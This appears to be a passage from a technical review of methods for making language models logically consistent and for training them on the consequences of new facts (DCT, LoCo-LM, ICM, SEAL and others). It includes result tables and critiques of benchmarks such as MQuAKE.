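A second test measured coherence on 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". The paper doesn't list how often the model called both claims false, but this can be calculated from the other figures.

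| Method | Both called true (%) | Both called false (%, calculated) | Both correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 34.4 | 18.4 | 36.8 |
| DCT, seeds only | 20.4 | 28.8 | 47.6 |
| DCT, contradictions only | 12.0 | 36.8 | 47.6 |
| DCT, implications and contradictions | 19.2 | 27.6 | 49.6 |

DCT makes the model much less likely to accept two incompatible claims, although the full method and the seeds-only version differ by three pairs out of 250. Much of the improvement comes from the model answering "false" more often. The share of pairs in which it gave both claims the same label fell only from 52.8% to 46.8%. Calling both claims false is coherent, since Zendaya might have grown up in a third country, but it is wrong for every pair in this test. The problem is clearest in the version trained only on contradictions, which has the best coherence score but gets no more pairs right than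 the seeds-only version.

The pattern is similar with other kinds of seed. In the supervised test, the researchers drew 20 claims from CREAK's training set and used the true ones as seeds. Ordinary fine-tuning on them reached 77.2 ± 5.4%, DCT 80.6 ± 3.1%, and DCT with double-checking 81.7 ± 1.9%. Adding the 586 statements from the main experiment raised the score to 84.9 ± 0.9%.

In the transductive test, the model had the test claims in advance, but not their labels. For each claim it generated related factual statements, and training on these alone gave a score of 84.5%. Adding their implications and contradictions lowered the score to 80.3%, and double-checking then raised it to 85.5%. The error ranges are half a point or less, so the one-point net gain from implications is probably real, but it is small given that it took more than twice as many training statements. All three versions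 beat a method that applied the same consistency check to each claim when the question was asked, without fine-tuning (77.7%).

Double-checking removes many valid statements along with the invalid ones. The researchers checked 100 generated implications and contradictions from the supervised test by hand and found 74 valid (the figure is 76% later in the paper's text). Double-checking kept 33, of which 27 (82%) were valid. It removed 20 of the 26 invalid statements, but also 47 of the 74 valid ones. That loss is reasonable when a model can generate thousands more statements, as in the transductive test. In the main experiment, double-checking made almost no difference.

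### Later ways to train for consistency

DCT makes a model more consistent by choosing which text to train it on. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) instead build consistency into the training loss. Their method, LoCo-LM, starts from a given set of facts and rules, such as "if an albatross is a bird, it can fly". It adds up the probabilities of all the label combinations that obey a rule, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that sum.

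In the Boris Johnson example, the probabilities of the five consistent combinations add up to 0.549. DCT would pick the best of the five and train the model on the statements it marks as true. LoCo-LM would raise the total towards 1, mainly by lowering the model's probabilities for Boston and New York, and it would lower Boston's faster.

Calanzone and colleagues also used a compressed version of Llama-2-7B. Its average over six measures of accuracy and consistency was 0.41 without examples in the prompt, 0.48 with them and 0.80 after training on a combination of rules. Training only on implications raised factual accuracy to 0.98, but the model then gave opposite answers to a statement and its negation only 1% of the time, down from 34%. Consistency of one kind evidently doesn't guarantee another, so DCT's result on a single kind of pair is limited evidence of consistency in general.

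LoCo-LM needs someone to supply correct rules, whereas in DCT the model generates its own implications. Calanzone and colleagues suggest combining the two by first extracting a model's beliefs with a method like DCT and then applying the LoCo-LM loss.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, stay closer to DCT's unsupervised form. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a model label a set of claims and then fine-tunes it on the labels. It searches for the labels that maximise

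U = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled claims) − I

where yᵢ is the label of claim xᵢ, I is the number of logical contradictions and α sets the balance between the two terms. The search begins with a few random labels, usually eight, then adds or revises one label at a time and repairs contradictions as it goes. DCT estimates the truth of each statement separately, but here every label depends on all the others. A claim that the model doubts on its own can therefore end up as true because the rest of the set supports it.

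On TruthfulQA, the largest Llama model that Wen and colleagues tested reached 90.9% after training on ICM's labels and 92.0% after training on the correct ones. Removing the logical rule made the result only moderately worse. But the rule was essential on a task of choosing the better of two answers, because without it the search almost always gave every example the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability, the first term, matters most. This fits the CREAK results, where self-labelled seeds produced most of the gain and explicit logic a smaller part.

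Some of ICM's improvement has a simpler explanation, which is that examples evidently help a great deal by showing the model the form of the task, whatever their labels. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that putting randomly labelled examples in the prompt recovered 53% to 93% of the performance gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled ones. This explanation applies less to DCT, whose baseline prompt already contained labelled examples, but fine-tuning on 93 self-labelled claims could still have taught the model more about the task than about the facts.

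Methods of this type can also settle on the wrong concept. When Wen and colleagues defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem had no link to the sun. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder tests for several such techniques, though not for DCT, in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Most techniques sorted a set of political statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. None did reliably well when the data had a distracting feature, very uneven numbers of true and false examples, or questions without a definite answer. DCT also relies on the model's own truth labels, and CREAK is a mild test of those labels because its factual claims are clear.

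More recent work often replaces fine-tuning on selected text with reinforcement learning. *Position* (2026) argues for a general training objective that scores pairs of answers by whether they satisfy a relation such as entailment. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) rewards a model when its verdict on a whole set of rules agrees with its separate verdicts on each rule. Fine-tuning had worked poorly in early trials because the model was so often inconsistent that collecting consistent examples took too much computing.

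*Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards a model when its description of its own behaviour correctly predicts what it does. If the model's stated rule is to refuse a certain request but it complies, training can change either the behaviour or the rule. DCT likewise has to choose between a seed and a contradiction when both look true, using only the model's original probabilities.

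## Training a model on the consequences of a new fact

When a user supplies the new fact, DCT labels it true, has the model derive consequences and fine-tunes the model on them. Deriving useful consequences is the hard part, because a new fact often implies little unless it is combined with other facts, such as whom Sunak married.

### From an edit to training text

Afra Feyza Akyürek, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues therefore have the model recall related facts before it derives anything. Their prompt contains a worked example with a false claim about Stephen Hawking, and the model follows the same pattern for each real edit:

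1. The edit is "Stephen Hawking was born and raised in Russia."
2. The model lists five related facts, such as "The capital of Russia is Moscow."
3. It combines these with the edit to derive implications, such as "The capital of Stephen Hawking's home country is Moscow."
4. A second prompt turns each implication into a question, here something like "What is the capital of Stephen Hawking's home country?" The implication itself serves as the answer.
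5. The model trains on the questions and answers.

The paper calls the statements from step 3 correlative implications. A simpler prompt skips step 2 and asks for implications directly.

The consistency check has almost no effect here. If the edit is true, everything the model generated as an implication must also be true, so the check keeps all of it. Double-checking could remove bad inferences, but the paper reports no updating results with that step.

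### Results on multi-hop questions

The main test used the counterfactual part of MQuAKE, where the edits are invented. The table shows the percentage of multi-hop questions that Llama-2-7B answered correctly. In "Continuations", a method by Shankar Padmanabhan and colleagues, the model continues a text that starts with the edit and then trains on the continuation.

| Method | 10 edits | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
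|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the edits | 0.7 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| Continuations | 4.4 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| MEMIT | 11.1 | 11.7 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| MeLLo (retrieval) | 15.3 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| DCT, plain implications | 20.0 | 20.5 | 14.0 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
| DCT, correlative implications | 41.7 | 29.4 | 25.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 |
| DCT, both kinds | 30.0 | 35.6 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 15.4 |

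With ten edits, the best version of DCT scores nearly three times as high as MeLLo. With 1,000 edits, it leads by four points, though the results at that size come from a single run. Most of the advantage comes from recalling related facts, since DCT with plain implications falls behind MeLLo from 100 edits onwards.

The paper's figures don't support its claim that combining both kinds of implication beats either kind alone on average. The combination did worse than correlative implications alone at 10 and 50 edits, and it averaged 23.1 over the five columns, against 24.6 for correlative implications. These differences may be noise, because a run with ten edits has only about 30 questions (three per edit) and the standard errors for DCT reach seven points.

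Many of the training statements were guesses. Afra Feyza Akyürek and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that only 30% of the plain implications and 36% of the correlative ones followed strictly from the edit, although 78% and 69% were plausible. One edit linked the American basketball player Chauncey Billups to pesäpallo, a Finnish bat-and-ball game. The model stated that pesäpallo is popular in Finland and then generated "Chauncey Billups was born in Finland". The prompt encourages such inferences, because one of its examples is that Hawking used roubles growing up. In a real update, the model would learn false claims about a real person along with the correct news.

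The prompt's examples, which concern the head of state, capital and continent of a person's home country, also resemble the questions in MQuAKE. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* that the benchmark draws on only 37 kinds of relation, and one of the questions they discuss is about the official language of the country where a man is a citizen. Some of DCT's lead may therefore come from a prompt that suits this benchmark.

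The experiment used only multi-hop questions about the edits and didn't test locality, which is whether the model kept its unrelated knowledge. Forgetting is a concern because DCT makes 30 passes over the training text by default.

Every edit in this test was false, so the scores also measure how well DCT can train a model to give false answers that fit together. The paper warns about this use, which could make a model more effective at generating misinformation.

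### Errors in MQuAKE

Most researchers who use MQuAKE test on a subset of 3,000 items. Each item has one multi-hop question in three phrasings and the edits that change its answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *DeepEdit* that 998 of these items have a wrong reference answer when all the edits apply at once, because an edit from one item changes a fact that another item relies on.

The later audit by Zhong, Lu and colleagues confirmed this number and showed how it depends on the size of the test. In a set of 100 edited items, 14 conflict with another item, compared with 265 in a set of 1,000.

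They also found 672 items in which all three phrasings leave out part of the question. One item is meant to ask for the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but every phrasing asks for Mohler's own religion. A model that has correctly learned an edit about his employer would still get this question wrong.

DCT's results come from the full counterfactual set of about 9,200 items. If conflicts are about as common there, they hardly affect the result for ten edits but could spoil up to a quarter of the questions for 1,000 edits. The missing information is a problem for any number of edits, and the audit found it in 2,830 items of the full set, almost a third.

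Errors like these mostly lower the scores of more effective methods. When Zhong, Lu and colleagues corrected the data, MeLLo's score rose only from 14.4% to 14.6%, while that of their own retrieval method, GWalk, rose from 36.1% to 57.4%. DCT's scores are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, but the audit didn't retest DCT.

GWalk also affects how to interpret DCT's lead over MeLLo. GWalk stores edits as triples and has the model break a question into a subject and a series of relations. For the question about the prime minister's wife, these would be the United Kingdom, "head of government" and "spouse". GWalk looks up the United Kingdom's head of government among the edits and finds Sunak. It finds no edit about his spouse, so the model answers that part from what it learned in training.

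The GWalk scores above are for 1,000 edited items and Vicuna-7B, a chat version of the Llama 2 model that DCT used. Even on the unrepaired data, GWalk scored 36.1%, more than twice DCT's 15.4% for 1,000 edits. The comparison is rough because the questions and scoring differ, but it suggests that DCT's higher score than MeLLo with a small model is weak evidence that training on implications works better than retrieval.

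Researchers can avoid the conflicts by inserting the edits for one item at a time, as in the main experiments of *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024). The repaired benchmark instead hides any conflicting edits for each question. This works when the edits are kept in a store but not when they are written into the weights, so Zhong, Lu and colleagues provide a separate set of 6,334 items for methods like MEMIT and DCT.

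### The Reversal Curse

A model trained on "A is B" often fails when the question starts from B. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this the Reversal Curse. For example, after training on "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", a model may fail to name Karen Lawrence's child. The DCT paper used three of Berglund and colleagues' sets of facts and counted only exact answers as correct.

| Accuracy (%) | Same direction, fine-tuning | Same direction, DCT | Reversed, fine-tuning | Reversed, continuations | Reversed, DCT |
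|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child to parent | 95.3 | 87.9 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 48.3 |
| Person to description | 83.7 | 81.3 | 3.7 | 27.0 | 10.7 |
| Description to person | 99.7 | 99.7 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 15.7 |

Only the first set shows a large improvement, which comes with a seven-point drop in the original direction. On the second set, training on continuations works better than DCT.

DCT can help most when the model happens to write the reversed statement while listing implications. The model did this for 22% of the child-to-parent facts but only 6% of the person-to-description facts. This doesn't explain the result on the third set, where the model reversed 43% of the facts but answered only 15.7% of the reversed questions correctly. Exact scoring may be part of the reason, because the answers in that set are whole descriptions rather than names.

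Afra Feyza Akyürek and colleagues deliberately used a general prompt, because one written for this test could regenerate all the test answers. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) did include reversals among its prompt's examples. The study trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on facts about fictional celebrities. With plain fine-tuning, the model scored near zero on the reversed questions because it always gave higher ratings to names it had seen as answers during training. When model-written inferences were added to the training text, it scored close to the maximum. The scoring was also easier than DCT's, because the model only had to rate the right name above three wrong ones.

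Lampinen and colleagues also built datasets from made-up words, so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. One training sentence is "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the test is whether the model then rates glon as less dangerous than femp. The largest dataset describes 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles.

The model drew some inferences from single sentences, and others from one document with the rest of the training set also in the prompt. The second approach can combine facts from different documents, which DCT can't do because it works from one edit at a time plus whatever the model already knows.

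Training on the inferences improved both reversals and syllogisms (for example, if all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, then all troff are yomp). The model often did even better than when it had the articles in its prompt. But questions about a category stayed hard if the training text gave only one fact about it. The inferences add no new information to the training set. Lampinen and colleagues argue that they help because working them out in advance makes the existing information easier to use.

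### SEAL: learning to write better training text

DCT's prompt is fixed, so the model never finds out which of its implications were useful. SEAL adds this feedback. Zweiger and colleagues keep DCT's lists of implications, here drawn from a whole passage, but drop the truth labels and the consistency check. Instead, they reward the model for training text that leads to better answers. The aim is to maximise

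E₍C, τ₎ E_SE [ r(SE, τ, θ) ]

where C is a passage, τ is a set of questions about it, SE is the self-edit that the model with weights θ generates from C, and r is the reward after training on SE.

The model writes five lists of implications for each of 50 passages. SEAL fine-tunes a copy of the model on each list and tests the copy on the questions without showing it the passage. It does this three times per list and averages the scores. The best list for each passage earns the reward, and the model then trains on these 50 lists to write more like them. Zweiger and colleagues ran two such rounds. They had tried more elaborate kinds of reinforcement learning, but found the training unstable.

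In the test, Qwen2.5-7B answered 974 questions about 200 passages from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia passages with questions. The table shows its accuracy without the passage in the prompt, first when it trains on one passage at a time and then when it trains on all 200 together.

| Training text | One passage (%) | 200 passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
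| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the bare passage barely helps, as with the bare edits in DUnE. With one passage, SEAL's small model does about as well when trained on its own text as on text from the much larger GPT-4.1 (a difference of seven questions). With 200 passages, GPT-4.1's text is less useful than what the small model writes without reinforcement learning.

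But a different prompt is worth as much as SEAL's training. In an appendix, Zweiger and colleagues compare five prompts:

| Prompt | Before reinforcement learning (%) | After two rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| List of implications | 39.7 | 47.0 |
| Long list | 49.3 | 51.8 |
| Very long list | 45.0 | 52.1 |
| Rewrite the passage in several ways | 49.4 | 55.6 |
| Questions and answers | 37.3 | 48.7 |

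Simply asking for a long list of consequences gives 49.3%, more than the main result of 47.0%. In the example that Zweiger and colleagues show, reinforcement learning mainly made the self-edits longer and more detailed. Reinforcement learning improves the results with every prompt, but by only 2.5 points for the long list, which is below the range of 6 to 11 points they report for all cases.

Rewriting succeeded on SQuAD, where the questions are about details stated in the passage, so a model can do well by absorbing the text without drawing any conclusions from it. SEAL's results are evidence that a model can learn to write text it remembers well, but not evidence of propagation, which MQuAKE measures.

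Zweiger and colleagues also trained the model on passages one after another. Its accuracy on earlier passages declined gradually but didn't collapse. This experiment tested only whether the model retains earlier edits, so SEAL's effect on unrelated knowledge is as unclear as DCT's.

The method takes a lot of computation too. Scoring one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, because it involves fine-tuning and testing a copy of the model. A round of 750 such runs took about six hours on two Nvidia H100 processors. Each training passage must also come with questions and correct answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these itself while it still has the passage in its prompt.

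A self-edit can include training settings as well as text. In a second experiment, a smaller model chose how to vary the examples of a visual puzzle and how to train on them. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 20% to 72.5% on eight new puzzles. The researchers had selected these puzzles because the model could solve them with good settings.

### Implications, questions or paraphrases?

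In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) tested consequences more directly, using 75 invented news items and 375 questions that depend on understanding them. For example, one item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and the model has to work out that the addiplication of 3 and 4 is 28. Qwen2.5 models with at least three billion weights usually answered correctly when the news was in the prompt, but did poorly after plain fine-tuning on it.

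Park and colleagues then had the models write three kinds of training text about the news: paraphrases, implications, and questions with answers. Paraphrases were ineffective in the runs the researchers show for a model with 14 billion weights. Implications helped considerably, and questions with answers helped most. The model first wrote questions about the news, then answered them in a separate conversation with the news in its prompt. In mathematics and coding, training on these questions and answers brought the larger models almost to the level they reached with the news in the prompt.

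This is nearly the reverse of the order in SEAL's appendix, where, before reinforcement learning, rewriting did best and questions and answers did worst. The results most likely differ because the tests do. Paraphrases help a model remember what a text states, which is enough for SQuAD, but the *New News* questions require it to apply the text. DCT's procedure for MQuAKE, which turns implications into questions and answers, fits Park and colleagues' result well.

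They also found that the model learned almost nothing if the training text repeated the news before each question and answer. They think this happened because the answer was already easy to predict from the news, so training had little left to correct. As a model got better at answering from its weights, it sometimes got worse at answering with the news in its prompt, though longer training often reversed this.

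Cheong, Cong and colleagues (*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, 2026) let the model write the instructions for its self-edits as well as follow them. They used SEAL's single-passage test with the newer Qwen3-8B and left the original passage out of the training text. Without a record of earlier attempts, the model's own instructions did about as well as SEAL's prompt for implications. With a record of the best and worst attempts, they reached 45.1%, while the human-written prompt for rewriting reached 50.3%. With or without the record, the model soon began writing nearly identical instructions, so it stopped exploring before it found anything better.
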